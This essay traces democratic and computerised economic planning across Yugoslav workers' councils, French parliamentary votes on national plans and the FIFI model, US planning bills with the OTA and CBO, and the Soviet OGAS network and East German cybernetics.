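Veljko Korać, another Belgrade philosopher, objected to measuring social advance by technical and economic progress. Mihailo Marković, who chaired the symposium on planning, had argued in an earlier article for the journal that Marx saw technology as only a detail of human practice. S. Morris Eames, an American philosopher at the summer school, quoted this with approval in his paper "Social Planning and Individual Freedom". Eames defined freedom as the power to form purposes. He argued that people can have this power in a large organisation only if it informs and consults them, lets them discuss a plan and its effects, and gives them a part in the decision. He contrasted this with the view of a former president of the United States Chamber of Commerce, who had wanted suggestion boxes in every workshop so long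 as the workers never got the idea that they were running the business.

Eames would have given each decision to the people who know the work. In a clothing factory, the cutters would decide how to cut the cloth and be responsible if a bad cut made the seams rip. The machine operators who sew the seams and the customers should also have a way to influence the cutters. This works well for cutting cloth, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the country should make more clothes or more machines, because no group of workers has special knowledge of that. The three blocs show that Eames was too hopeful in thinking that if people discussed a problem intelligently, "the most rational plan of action is bound to emerge".

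### Who spoke in the workers' councils

In 1966 the sociologist Josip Obradović began a six-month pilot study of council meetings in four firms, which he then extended to twenty firms in Bosnia, Croatia, Macedonia and Serbia (Obradović 1972). Observers sat in on every council meeting for three years and recorded how often and for how long people spoke, how often they explained something or made a proposal, and how many of their proposals the council accepted. Obradović then analysed four subjects: the market, cooperation with other firms, the firm's internal finances and the distribution of wages.

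People with more education dominated all four. Managers and staff from the central expert departments were the most active. Most of the active participants belonged to the League of Communists, the ruling party, but surprisingly, most did not belong to the council. These outsiders gave more explanations than the elected members, made more proposals, and got more of them accepted.

Speaking more in a meeting does not prove that someone had more influence over the decision. A finance director naturally talks a lot when the council asks for the accounts, and workers may influence him without speaking if he leaves out proposals they would reject. Obradović could not observe this influence, or bargains made before the meeting. But the count of accepted proposals is harder to explain away, and ordinary workers surely had opinions about wages. The elected members could still vote, but mostly on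 other people's proposals, which is the plan factory's weakness on a smaller scale.

In the early 1970s the American psychologist Arnold Tannenbaum and his colleagues asked people in factories in five countries how much influence each level of their firm had. Respondents in Yugoslavia, as elsewhere, rated managers as more influential than workers, but the gap was smaller than in Italy or Austria. The survey recorded opinions rather than observed influence, so its results do not contradict Obradović. They suggest that the councils gave workers some influence, though much less than the law promised.

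Later the balance seems to have shifted further towards the managers. *Democracy without empowerment* describes a division between a "thinking tank" and a "working tank" inside the firms, and concludes that by the 1980s self-management was an impotent formality. Yugoslavia is a poor test of councils with full power because the party never let them rule, as Castoriadis could reply, but this does not explain why education mattered so much in the meetings. Castoriadis and Abendroth both put their hopes in better schooling, and Castoriadis also wanted people to rotate between jobs, including between workshop and office. Obradović's results suggest that these measures would matter at least as much as the right to recall a delegate.

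### Designs for democratic planning in 2025 and 2026

Recent designs mostly avoid a single vote on a national plan. Groos and Sorg (2025), in *Creative Construction*, present democratic planning as a range of approaches that have cooperation in common. Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel's participatory economics, from 1991, is one of the older models that people still discuss. Councils of workers and consumers submit proposals, an office announces provisional prices, and the councils revise their proposals until supply matches demand. The process resembles the rounds of proposals that Castoriadis described, but prices replace most of the voting. This makes the order of votes less important and the office's rule for changing prices more important.

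In *Más allá del capitalismo—2*, the Spanish version of a 2025 essay, the American historian and social theorist Aaron Benanav argues that imposing a single, uniform plan was a mistake because it pushed aside wider aims to maximise output and ignored real local differences. He expects people to go on disagreeing about ethics and politics however they organise the economy. In that essay and the one before it, he proposes two digital currencies, credits for consumption and points for production, so that nobody can turn success in production into private wealth. Markets would continue, but an elected board for each sector would direct investment and judge the results by several measures, such as cleaner energy, better care and shorter working hours. In *Beyond capitalism*, Benanav (2026) suggests a sequence of major reforms by which a country could reach this design without wrecking its economy.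 Each reform would shift the balance of power and make room for the next.

The elected boards have some advantages over the plan factory. Each board deals with a subject that its voters know something about, and a bad choice by one board does not commit the whole country. Because there are several measures, nobody has to agree on an objective function before starting. But the sectors draw on the same labour. If a fuel board and a machine board each planned for 60 units of final use, together they would need more hours than the country has. Somebody has to divide the hours between them, which raises the same questions about who drafts the options and in what order people vote on them.

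*Artificial Utopia* suggests simulating such bodies to see how they would behave. A program would select artificial citizens, present them with issues and let them decide, and another model would have democratic firms compete with ordinary ones. An experimenter could change the order of the votes or remove an option from the ballot, and see how often the result changed. That would be an easy way to discover faults like the one in Castoriadis's majority rule. It would be less useful for learning whether workers would speak up in a meeting with their finance director, because the programmer would have to decide beforehand how bold the artificial workers were.

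## Parliaments and the national plan in France and the United States

In November 1964 the French government asked parliament to approve the main options for the next five-year plan, a year before the finished plan was due. Parliament thus came closer to choosing among calculated national plans than Yugoslav workers, who never had a set to choose from. In 1975 two American senators proposed that Congress vote on a national plan too. Their bill failed, but by then Congress had begun to hire its own analysts.

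### How France made its plans

A French plan started in the planning commissariat, a small government office that Jean Monnet ran in its first years. The commissariat roughly estimated how fast the economy could grow and how much that would allow for consumption, investment and public services. Commissions of officials, employers, trade unionists, farmers and experts then worked out the consequences for each industry. Monnet thanked more than a thousand people for their help with the first plan, and about 3,000 took part in the sixth. The commissariat combined the commissions' results into a plan, which the government adopted.

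French members of parliament had little involvement in the national plan. Senator Jean Filippi documented their role in a committee report, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires économiques* (1964). The last two rows of the table extend his record to 1971.

| Plan | Years | What parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1947–1953 | Nothing; the government issued the plan by decree |
| Second | 1954–1957 | Approved it in March 1956, over two years after it began |
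| Third | 1958–1961 | Nothing; the government issued the plan by decree |
| Fourth | 1962–1965 | Approved it in August 1962, seven months after it began |
| Fifth | 1966–1970 | Debated the options in late 1964 and the plan in November 1965 |
| Sixth | 1971–1975 | Debated the options in June 1970 and the plan in June 1971 |

Pierre Mendès France, prime minister in 1954 and 1955, made the best-known complaint in *La République moderne* (1962), that deputies received a finished plan they could only accept or reject. He wanted each plan to last as long as a parliament, so that voters could choose between programmes and later judge the results. His complaint applied even to the Fourth Plan, because a deputy who wanted more housing and fewer factories would have had to undo months of agreements between the commissions.

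The law of 4 August 1962, which approved the Fourth Plan, was meant to fix this. Its second article required the government to bring the main options to parliament before instructing the planning commissioner. The options had to cover economic growth, the division of output between investment and consumption, the kinds of consumption to favour, and social and regional policy. The finance minister also promised to present any alternatives the government judged desirable or possible.

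### The vote of November 1964

The government sent parliament four volumes, about 350 pages in all, in the middle of the budget session. The deputy Georges Juskiewenski protested in the Assemblée nationale that they had arrived less than eight days before the debate. He suggested a special session for future plans, needed only once every five years, but the prime minister, Georges Pompidou, was not interested.

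The report recommended growth of about 5 per cent a year. It gave full figures for only one other rate, 3.7 per cent, which would have caused unemployment. The Economic and Social Council, an advisory body that included employers and unions, called this slower variant a "repoussoir", meaning something included to make the preferred choice look better. The report mentioned faster growth but gave no figures for it. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral des séances* (1964), the centrist deputy Jacques Duhamel told ministers that their own staff had studied growth of 5.5 and 6 per cent and that the government had kept both out of the report. He asked whether anyone could really speak of a choice.

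Pierre Massé, the planning commissioner, wanted to stop at 5 per cent growth mainly to keep a safety margin against overheating, though he admitted that economists could not yet calculate one precisely. He also told the senators that at 5.5 per cent, firms would have to invest over 6 per cent more each year, exports would have to grow faster from a level that was already hard to reach, and working hours could not fall as much. Income per head would gain only about 0.2 points a year. Filippi thought Massé was too pessimistic and called faster growth "a problem of will more than of means".

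French output grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1966 to 1970, despite the strikes of 1968. But the government had to devalue the franc in 1969, so neither man was clearly proved right.

The report was more useful on smaller questions. Cutting the working week by a tenth, to about 40 hours, would reduce yearly real wage growth by roughly a third. A fifth week of paid holiday would cut output growth over the five years by about two points. Deputies could understand and argue about trade-offs like these. But each variant changed only one thing, and nobody had combined them into the second complete plan that the Economic and Social Council had wanted.

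Military spending and aid to poor countries, two of the largest choices, were missing because the government had fixed them before the planners began. Filippi pointed out that the planning commissioner had to take them as given, but that for parliament they were among the fundamental options. Senators therefore asked Massé whether cutting both could raise growth to 6 per cent. He answered that cutting aid by a third would add 0.1 points. The other 0.9 points would have to come from buying fewer weapons and moving 500,000 to 600,000 of the armed forces' 800,000 people into other work, which he called the negation of national defence. Parliament needed this kind of answer. Massé gave it to a Senate committee on 26 November, the day the Assembly voted.

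One small party did produce a complete alternative. The Unified Socialist Party, known as the PSU, to which Mendès France belonged, published its own calculations in PSU's *Le contre-plan présenté par le P.S.U* (1964). It wanted to show "with figures to back it up" that the government's plan was not the only possible one. Filippi reproduced the results in his report, in billions of 1960 francs for the year 1970:

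| | Government | PSU |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 300.2 | 310.2 |
| Military purchases | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| Business investment | 61.6 | 63.6 |
| Housing | 24.1 | 27.2 |
| Public facilities | 16.1 | 17.7 |

The PSU wanted shorter hours and earlier retirement, which would take 0.95 percentage points off yearly growth. It expected to gain 1.45 points from more investment, higher productivity and about 800,000 extra workers, many of them women or people leaving farms, so its plan had growth of 5.5 per cent instead of 5. Massé replied that such a plan would raise prices sharply and need a lot of immigration, and that the PSU had not worked out what would happen to incomes and prices. The last criticism was fair. Still, the PSU had produced an alternative to the government's plan with few deputies and no planning office.

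None of this reached a separate vote. Pierre Dumas, a junior minister, told the senators that parliament could not amend the report itself. The government would announce any changes it was willing to make, and each house would then vote on the whole. In the Assembly the government also used the "blocked vote", a constitutional procedure that lets ministers demand a single vote on their own text. The bill passed by 353 votes to 120. The Senate's economic committee wanted to add a clause to ask the government to look for ways to make the economy grow faster, and to give employees the proceeds, up to 1 per cent of national output. The printed text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi portant approbation d'un rapport sur les principales options* (1964), shows that the Senate passed the bill without this clause on 8 December.

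Parliament therefore changed nothing in the law. It got a few promises from Pompidou, who said that the plan would favour low wages and that the Rhine–Rhône link would be a waterway. The unelected Economic and Social Council arguably achieved more. After hearing its opinion, the government revised the report on more than a dozen points and set the cut in working hours at an hour and a half a week, though it did not change the general conclusions.

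The 353 deputies might well have voted the same way under any procedure, since the government had a large majority. But they lost the chance to support the plan and still ask for more housing. The finished plan came back to them in November 1965. The deputy Louis Escande began his speech by saying that he had lost two thirds of his speaking time (Assemblée nationale, 1965). The Assembly adopted the government's text, again at the prime minister's demand.

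The Fifth Plan also had a feedback device, a set of warning lights called *clignotants*. If prices or unemployment rose too far, or growth or the trade balance fell too low, the government would have to review its policy, but it could decide for itself what to do. Duhamel suspected that the government would use the lights to explain why it was not carrying out the plan.

### FIFI and the Sixth Plan

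The planners used a computer model much more heavily for the Sixth Plan. About a dozen people at INSEE, the national statistics institute, started work on the model in 1966 and called it FIFI, short for "physico-financial". Angeletti (2021) reconstructs its history from the archives and forty interviews in *How economics frames political debates*. FIFI had about 1,600 equations and needed almost 3,500 figures from outside the model, such as the length of the working week. The programmers worked at night with punch cards and opened champagne when the model first produced a consistent answer.

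FIFI described only 1975, the last year of the plan. The team first calculated a "starting-point account" of the economy under unchanged policy. Its final version had growth of 5.4 per cent a year, prices rising by 3.5 per cent a year and 395,000 people out of work. The team then changed inputs to represent a new policy and ran the model again. Each of these runs, called a "variant", was more a simulated policy than a full plan. For example, more competition in industries without foreign rivals raised simulated output in 1975 by 0.1 per cent, and a shorter working week lowered it by 0.44 per cent. Like Norway's MODIS, FIFI had no objective function.

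The most important assumption in FIFI was that foreign firms set the price in industries exposed to imports. Raymond Courbis, who had worked out the theory behind the model, explained this assumption in the journal issue *Modèles pour le plan* (1973). Suppose a French factory has to sell a pump for 100 francs because a German one costs that much. It pays 60 francs in wages and 25 for materials, which leaves 15 for investment. If wages rise by a tenth, only 9 francs are left. The factory invests less, its output falls behind, and imports take its place. A bakery could raise its prices instead, because it doesn't compete with imports. In a model like this, higher wages in exposed industries tend to reduce growth, even though they give people more to spend.

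Angeletti counts about forty variants run on the model, most of them proposed by the modellers. The main planning commission could ask for others. Its 64 members included trade unionists, industrialists and senior civil servants, but Angeletti does not mention any deputies. None of the members could operate the model themselves, and some union representatives complained that they never saw the variants they had requested.

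Employers asked about growth as fast as Japan's. FIFI could not start from a growth rate, because growth was one of its results, but the modellers tried hard to find policies that would come close to it. The CGT, the largest union federation and close to the Communist Party, asked for a variant with larger wage rises for the low-paid and smaller ones for everyone else. Nobody ran this variant. FIFI calculated wages from prices and unemployment, so nobody could set them as a policy. It also did not separate high earners from low earners. The team had considered using INSEE's occupational classes but decided they were not worth the trouble, because they would have multiplied the number of possible variants.

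The modellers could argue that no French government sets most wages, so it was realistic to treat them as a result rather than a policy choice. The CGT partly agreed. It said wages came out of a struggle between employers, workers and the state, but that an equation could not fully capture this. It also objected that the team had estimated the coefficients without data from 1954 and 1968, when wage demands were strongest. This is a good statistical objection, because an equation fitted only to quiet years is a poor guide to what happens in a year of strikes.

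Henri Krasucki, speaking for the CGT, called the model interesting research but "far from an operational instrument". He said people could get answers from cybernetics only to the questions they asked, and that those questions were not neutral. The CGT eventually rejected the Sixth Plan's options and the analysis behind them. The CFDT, a smaller federation that had pressed for democratic planning, stopped asking for variants and walked out in September 1970.

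Economists also had doubts. Phan (1973), in *Le modèle FIFI et la politique à moyen terme*, found that the equations have a solution only if the parameters meet certain conditions, and that they do not always meet them. The planners knew that one forecast for 1975 was not enough. *Six schémas structurels pour 1975* used FIFI to explore six paths for the economy, changing many assumptions together.

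FIFI gave Parliament more than it had received in 1964. The planners prepared three accounts, with growth of 5.5, 6 and 6.5 per cent, which became the basis for the political debate. Prime minister Jacques Chaban-Delmas opened the discussion of the options in the Assemblée nationale (1970) on 15 June, and the Senate voted on 26 June. The deputies had figures for faster growth, as Duhamel had wanted. But all three accounts came from one model, in which wages were a result, so a deputy who shared the CGT's view had no option to vote for. In the debate on the finished plan a year later, one deputy complained that members did not want to vote "only by acclamation" on texts they received in sessions that were too short.

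Angeletti's evidence shows who could have their questions run through the FIFI model, but not what the government would have chosen without the model. Chaban-Delmas might have wanted competitive industry and moderate wages anyway. Angeletti points out that the unions had no computing centre of their own to produce rival figures. The PSU had produced such figures in 1964, but the official calculations had since become much harder to match.

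### Democratic planning in the United States

The United States had no national plan, so Americans who wanted a democratic one first had to argue for having a plan at all. "The Triple Revolution", the memorandum that closes Fromm's *Socialist Humanism*, did so in March 1964. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the socialist Norman Thomas. They told President Lyndon Johnson that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, would soon produce almost unlimited goods with very little labour. People would therefore need an income whether or not they had a job. Under their proposal, planning agencies would gather information about people's needs at every level of society, and elected representatives would debate those needs and settle a national list of requirements.

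The memorandum put elected bodies in charge of the goals but did not explain how a list of needs would become a plan, or what would happen when the needs exceeded what the country could produce. Its forecast was also badly timed, since American unemployment fell below 4 per cent in 1966. A national commission on automation reported that year that weak demand, more than machines, had caused the earlier unemployment.

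The idea returned in a more practical form after the 1973 oil crisis, when unemployment rose to 9 per cent. Wassily Leontief, who had developed input-output tables in America, and Leonard Woodcock, the president of the car workers' union, led a committee campaigning for national planning. In May 1975 Senators Hubert Humphrey, a Democrat, and Jacob Javits, a Republican, introduced the Balanced Growth and Economic Planning Act.

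The bill would have created a three-person Economic Planning Board in the president's office to draft the plan, which the president would then send to Congress. Both houses could approve it, reject it or propose changes in a joint statement that did not have the force of law. On paper, this gave Congress more power than French deputies had, because it could alter parts of the plan. But according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Balanced Growth and Economic Planning Act of 1975*, the president would submit one long-term plan under the bill. Unless the board also published the plans it had rejected, Congress would have been in much the same position as Duhamel.

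In "National Economic Planning: Methods and Problems" (1976), Leontief argued that planning means choosing among several feasible scenarios. Experts would work out the scenarios, and the choice would be political. He thought people could choose properly only if they saw each scenario in concrete detail, since they could learn little about how anyone would live from a growth rate and an average unemployment rate. The three growth rates of 1970 gave too little detail to meet that standard.

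Friedrich Hayek attacked the proposal in January 1976 in "The New Confusion about 'Planning'". He wrote that every sensible person and firm plans, and that supporters of the bill were using this harmless sense of the word to recommend central direction of the economy. He repeated his argument that no office could gather the scattered knowledge this would require. He added that Leontief's tables describe the past and do not show how best to produce thousands of different things in the future.

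He also picked out a passage from the committee's founding statement, under which the planning office would not set goals for General Motors or any other company, but would indicate how many cars the country was likely to need in five years and try to get the industry to act accordingly. This is a real weakness in the proposal, because if the country needs ten million cars, somebody has to decide how many each company makes. The office would either make that decision, and so give orders to companies after all, or do no more than publish a forecast.

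Leontief had a partial answer to the point about old data. He had long wanted economists to collect figures on new techniques directly from engineers and managers. Massé's defence of the French plan partly answered the point about cars. He called the plan a "reducer of uncertainty" that helped firms invest by showing them what others expected. It's hard to know how much this achieved. Filippi quotes a French financial authority who compared the plan to Chantecler, the cockerel who believed his crowing made the sun rise.

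The American Enterprise Institute's *Economic Planning and the Improvement of Economic Policy*, a critique from the time of the bill, objected to the bill's vague goals and examined how a forecast can become a requirement. One section is titled "Democratic Coercion". Hayek's friends and the French unions, though on opposite sides, had both noticed that a vote in parliament does not make a plan voluntary for the people who lose. The pamphlet focused more on improving economic statistics and how federal agencies make decisions.

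The bill never passed. Part of it went into the Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978, usually called Humphrey–Hawkins, which made full employment a national goal. The president had to set yearly targets, and the central bank had to report to Congress twice a year. Those reports were the part of the act that lasted. The act aimed for unemployment of 4 per cent by 1983, but the rate that year averaged 9.6 per cent. It created no planning board, and it ruled out using its provisions to control production or wages. The text, as reproduced by Budget Counsel (2016), puts "primary emphasis" on private jobs. Congress had voted for a goal but not for any means of reaching it, almost the reverse of the parliament Schelsky described, where the means had displaced the goals.

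### Giving legislators their own analysts

Congress had meanwhile taken a more modest approach to experts, founding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. Committees requested most of the studies, which usually set out several policy options and what each would involve but left the recommendation to the politicians. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the OTA became neutral largely because it had to serve rival committees and both parties, any of which could turn against it.

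The clearest sign of the OTA's influence may be its 1983 study of lie detectors, which found very little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them that way, though others had also campaigned for the ban. Also in 1988, the OTA examined the software for President Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence system and found a significant chance that it would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in battle. Legislators would otherwise have had to trust the Pentagon on this kind of technical question. Congress still went on funding missile defence research.

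The OTA's reports often took a year or two, and critics said they came too late for the votes they were meant to inform. After winning both houses of Congress in 1994, the Republicans closed the OTA in September 1995 to save about $22 million a year. France had copied the idea in 1983, when it created a parliamentary office for scientific and technological choices.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has lasted much longer. Congress created it in 1974, during a fight with President Richard Nixon over his refusal to spend money it had voted. Until then, legislators had depended heavily on the president's budget office for their figures. The CBO forecasts what will happen to the budget if the law stays the same, then estimates how a bill would change that. This is similar to FIFI's starting-point account and variants, except that elected members decide what to test. The law requires an estimate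 for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and the CBO makes no recommendations.

Estimates by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) can hurt a president. Bill Clinton's administration said in 1993 that its health plan would reduce the federal deficit by nearly $60 billion over six years. The CBO estimated in February 1994 that the plan would increase it by $74 billion. The plan failed that autumn. The estimate was not the only reason, but it gave the plan's many opponents a figure that Clinton's own party had to take seriously. Legislators can still vote without waiting for the CBO's estimates. In 2017 the CBO calculated that the Republicans' first bill to replace Barack Obama's health law would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. The House passed a revised bill before the CBO had finished the new estimate, and the Senate then narrowly rejected a smaller bill.

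The CBO also makes mistakes. In 2010 it expected about 21 million people to buy insurance through the new public exchanges in 2016, but about 10 million did. Anyone could see the error because the estimates are public, whereas the CGT could not check a variant that nobody had run.

Several members of Congress have tried to bring back the OTA. They would not need a new law, because Congress cut off the office's funding but never repealed the law that created it. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart it, but the final budget left this out. That same year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team that does some of the same work. In a review requested by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration preferred strengthening existing agencies to reopening the OTA. In 2025 House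 appropriators tried to cut the GAO's budget by about half. The 2026 spending law kept the GAO's budget roughly level and gave nothing to the OTA, which still has no staff.

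## Control of economic data in the Soviet bloc

Deputies in the Supreme Soviet, the parliament in Moscow, had no equivalent of the Congressional Budget Office, which members of the US Congress could ask from 1975 for alternatives to the president's figures. They had little use for such an office, because each seat had a single candidate, official results gave these candidates more than 99 per cent of the vote, and the deputies met for a few days a year and approved the plan unanimously. With no real vote to win, Soviet officials competed over who supplied the leadership's figures and who could check them.

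An official's career depended on what his superiors believed about his factory or ministry, and most of their information came from reports he and his staff wrote. A factory director who admitted spare capacity could expect a higher target the next year, so many directors hid some capacity and asked for more supplies than they needed.

A computer does not solve the problem of false reporting. In the economy of fuel and machines, producing a unit of fuel takes 0.4 units of machines. Suppose the fuel directors report 0.5 so that they can keep some machines in reserve. The computer then calculates that plan A, with 60 units of fuel and 30 of machines for final use, would take 300 hours of labour. The country has only 275, so the planners reject the plan, although it would actually take 265. The directors have in effect vetoed it without using the computer. Oskar Lange's computer, which was to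 replace the market, would have done the calculation in under a second, but with the same error.

### Glushkov's network

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, wanted planners to see the factories' figures directly. Anatoliy Kitov, an engineer, had already proposed a national computer network in 1959, but the armed forces did not want to share information with civilian planners. In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, asked Glushkov to start work on a computerised control system for the economy. The project later took the name OGAS, the Russian initials of a national automated system for collecting and processing economic information.

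Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* prints the memoir that Glushkov dictated to his daughter in January 1982, shortly before he died. His account is lively, and he resented having lost the fight. *Проект общегосударственной автоматизированной системы управления советской экономикой (ОГАС) и проблемы его реализации* (Kuteinikov, 2011) draws on government archives and differs from the memoir on some dates and figures.

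Glushkov prepared thoroughly. He could visit any minister, or sit in a corner at Gosplan, the state planning agency, and watch its chairman make decisions. In 1963 alone he went to at least a hundred factories, mines and farms. The draft of 1964 had three tiers:

| Tier | Location | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Enterprises and organisations | About 20,000 | Collect and process local data |
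| Regional | Large industrial cities | 100 to 200 | Combine local data and exchange it over fast lines |
| Head centre | Moscow | 1 | Run the network and serve the government |

The economist Vasily Nemchinov had suggested a simpler system, in which the state would build large computing centres in the main cities and people from each agency would bring their problems and collect their results. Every agency could then keep its data to itself. Glushkov instead wanted common data banks that a user could open from anywhere in the network after an automatic identity check, so that a planner in Moscow could look up a factory's figures without waiting for its ministry to pass them on.

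In his memoir, Glushkov mentions ways of protecting the information but does not specify who would have the right to read which figures or correct false ones. This is a large gap, because workers could dispute the plan if they could read its coefficients as well as supply them, but would merely become easier to watch if only Moscow could read them. According to Glushkov, a British newspaper accused him of helping the KGB, the security police, to gather citizens' thoughts. He dismissed this as Western propaganda, but his memoir does not explain what would have prevented such use.

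Glushkov also wanted electronic money. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded him to leave it out of his proposal, arguing that it would only stir up controversy. Glushkov sent the idea separately to the party's Central Committee, which never acted on it.

He estimated the whole system would cost 20 billion roubles over three five-year plans, and told Kosygin it would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined. He expected the first 5 billion to pay for itself within five years, and the system to return at least 100 billion within fifteen. Nobody had run a national system like this, so his estimate of its benefits was little more than a guess. Kuteinikov gives the original cost as 5 billion roubles, which may refer only to the first stage.

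Officials had good reasons to dislike the 1964 draft. It proposed moving up to a million people out of accounting, planning and supply work and retraining them for jobs in production. According to Kuteinikov, the economist Grigorii Khanin thought the network could also have revealed gigantic distortions in the national statistics, and so broken the bureaucracy's monopoly on economic information. A declassified CIA document similarly predicted that Soviet factory managers would resist integrated computer systems because "tight integration leaves little room for error or obfuscation".

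A shared network would have been better at catching some falsehoods than others. If a fuel plant claimed to have shipped 100 tonnes and its customers recorded 80, a computer with both records could find the difference at once. It could not easily catch the directors who reported needing 0.5 units of machines instead of 0.4, because the extra machines did arrive at their factories and only the people in the workshop knew they were idle.

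### The agencies and the decision of 1970

The government commission that reviewed the draft removed its entire economic part, including the mathematical models, and kept only the network. Glushkov recalled that the removed pages were so secret that they were burned and his institute could not keep a copy.

Glushkov's most determined opponent was Vadim Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration. Starovsky said that Lenin had founded the agency and that it already gave the government all the information it needed. Glushkov called this demagogy. The agency had influence because the government relied on it for figures, which Glushkov's system would have let the government look up itself.

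The government sent the project back for revision and gave the job to the statistical agency. Kuteinikov dates this decision to July 1965, while Glushkov remembered it as coming in November 1964. The agency counted the documents, reports and letters received by its offices in two remote places, Arkhangelsk in the north and Nukus in Central Asia, and used the counts to work out how fast the computers would have to be. The agency could learn from this how to process the existing reports faster, but not what the reports left out.

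In the same year Kosygin, now prime minister, launched an economic reform that made profit and sales more important in judging enterprises. Glushkov complained that economists had told Kosygin their reform would cost only the paper for the decree. Glushkov wanted to give the centre better information, while the market reformers wanted the centre to need less of it. Conyngham (1980), in *Technology and Decision Making*, describes OGAS as the technological version of reform and an evident successor to the unsuccessful reforms of 1965.

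The reform also brought back the central ministries and abolished the regional economic councils, which Glushkov's regional centres would have linked. Every ministry now wanted its own system. The statistical agency proposed a network based on its own data-processing stations, and Gosplan proposed computers for all the ministries. The word "unified" disappeared from the network's name. The separate systems were supposed to merge some day, and Glushkov compared the result to a hodge-podge soup.

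Soviet leaders became interested again at the end of the 1960s, when they learned of ARPANET, an American military project to connect computers at universities and government sites. Andrei Kirilenko, a Central Committee secretary, had once told Glushkov that he could raise a factory's output by 5 per cent just by making a speech there, but he now agreed to a new commission. It proposed a powerful state committee for improving management, with ten to fifteen research institutes. By Glushkov's account, everyone on the commission agreed except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

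The Politburo, the party's highest committee, discussed the proposal between 28 September and 8 October 1970. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, was in Baku for an anniversary, and Kosygin was in Egypt for President Nasser's funeral. Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm where a computer played music whenever a hen laid an egg. He suggested automating every poultry farm in the country before thinking about a national system.

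The Politburo then accepted a weaker proposal. A department inside the existing State Committee on Science and Technology would take the place of the proposed committee, and the country would get a network of computing centres without the economic models. Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, conceded that they might be making a mistake but thought the full project too revolutionary to carry out then. Glushkov answered that the economy's problems would force them to reconsider in the second half of the decade.

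Glushkov learned two years later that Garbuzov had also spoken to Kosygin and warned him that the Central Committee would use the new committee to monitor the economic decisions that Kosygin and his ministers made. Glushkov's account is second-hand and comes from the losing side, but it is plausible, because a body with access to every ministry's data could have checked all of them. According to Pivovarov (2023), in *Из истории создания Информационно-вычислительного центра ЦК КПСС (1969-1970 гг.)*, the party leadership had meanwhile decided, at the end of 1969 or early in 1970, to set up a computing centre for the Central Committee itself.

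### What the ministries built, and why the network failed

The Soviet Union installed about 6,900 automated management systems between 1966 and June 1984, including over 3,300 in enterprises and about 3,200 in government departments. The shared network made much less progress. Construction began only in the late 1970s. In December 1978 computers in Moscow, Riga, Kiev, Tashkent and Tomsk exchanged data, and by 1985 there were 21 regional centres, serving just over 2,000 enterprises and organisations.

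Glushkov's team finished another full design in 1980. It called for 200 shared centres, 2,500 for groups of users and 22,500 for individual organisations, all to be ready by 1990. The cost had risen from 5 billion to 40 billion roubles, largely because departments could now have their own centres. Kuteinikov concludes that the project had changed from a system for running the economy into a computing service for the agencies that already ran it.

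He considers these departmental interests the main obstacle, and Gerovitch reached a similar conclusion. What the country built supports this view. Ministries installed thousands of systems, so money and hostility to computers were unlikely to have been the only problems. The ministries bought computers they could control and neglected the part of the project that would have given others access to their data. The publisher's summary of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* gives a related explanation, attributing ARPANET's success to well-managed state subsidies and collaboration, which the Soviet project lacked.

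Malinovsky blames the party, which he thinks feared that scientific control of the economy would take away its power. Party leaders had reason to worry, but Kuteinikov warns that the sources do not show the motives behind the highest-level decisions. Glushkov suspected that American disinformation had influenced the Central Committee, but there is less evidence for this. He cited newspaper articles and rumours, and Soviet officials had reason to protect their departments without any influence from the CIA.

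Soviet planners also faced technical difficulties. Their computers in the 1970s had little memory, software was poor and trained staff were scarce. A factory's computer system could take five to ten years to design. The Times Higher Education review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* describes the planned network as rigid and many-tiered, almost the opposite of the flexible networks that American engineers were developing. A more flexible network might have kept working when one centre failed, but it would not have made the data more accurate.

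Kuteinikov adds that accurate calculations do not give anyone a reason to work better or save materials. Politics kept the Soviet Union from trying Glushkov's full plan, but with weak computers and weak incentives, the plan would probably have disappointed him anyway. By the late 1980s personal computers had made the design obsolete, and a law of June 1987 let enterprises plan much of their own production, which left less for a central system to calculate.

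### Georg Klaus and self-regulation in East Germany

The East German philosopher Georg Klaus used cybernetics to explain the purpose of the ruling party. He had studied mathematics before the Nazis arrested him for communist activity and later sent him to Dachau. Segal (2021), in *The Introduction of Cybernetics in the GDR*, credits Klaus with the main role in bringing cybernetics to East Germany, based partly on interviews with people who took part.

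Klaus argued in 1961 that cybernetics confirmed dialectical materialism, the official philosophy. Marxists held that cause and effect act on each other, and feedback was a precise example. This argument made an American science respectable, but Klaus also applied cybernetics to "democratic centralism", the rule that lower party bodies elect the higher ones and then obey them. He described the party as a learning system, which would need feedback from below. Segal thinks this description implicitly cast doubt on the party's leading role.

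Walter Ulbricht, the party leader, nevertheless told the party congress in January 1963 that cybernetics deserved special support. That year he introduced the New Economic System, which gave enterprises more responsibility, based industrial prices on production costs and planned profit, and replaced some orders with incentives. Baker writes in *Red Helmsman* (2011) that a generation of young technocrats saw cybernetic methods as part of the answer to the inefficiency and rigidity of Soviet planning.

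In 1965, Klaus and Gerda Schnauß used a theorem by the American engineer Claude Shannon to calculate how often the director of a group of enterprises should check a factory's output. Under the theorem, reconstructing a changing signal requires more than 2B measurements per unit of time, where B is the frequency of its fastest fluctuation. If output rises and falls over four weeks and never changes faster than that, the director has to check it more often than every two weeks. Daily checks would waste everyone's time, but if he checks exactly every four weeks, he always sees the same point in the cycle and thinks that nothing is changing.

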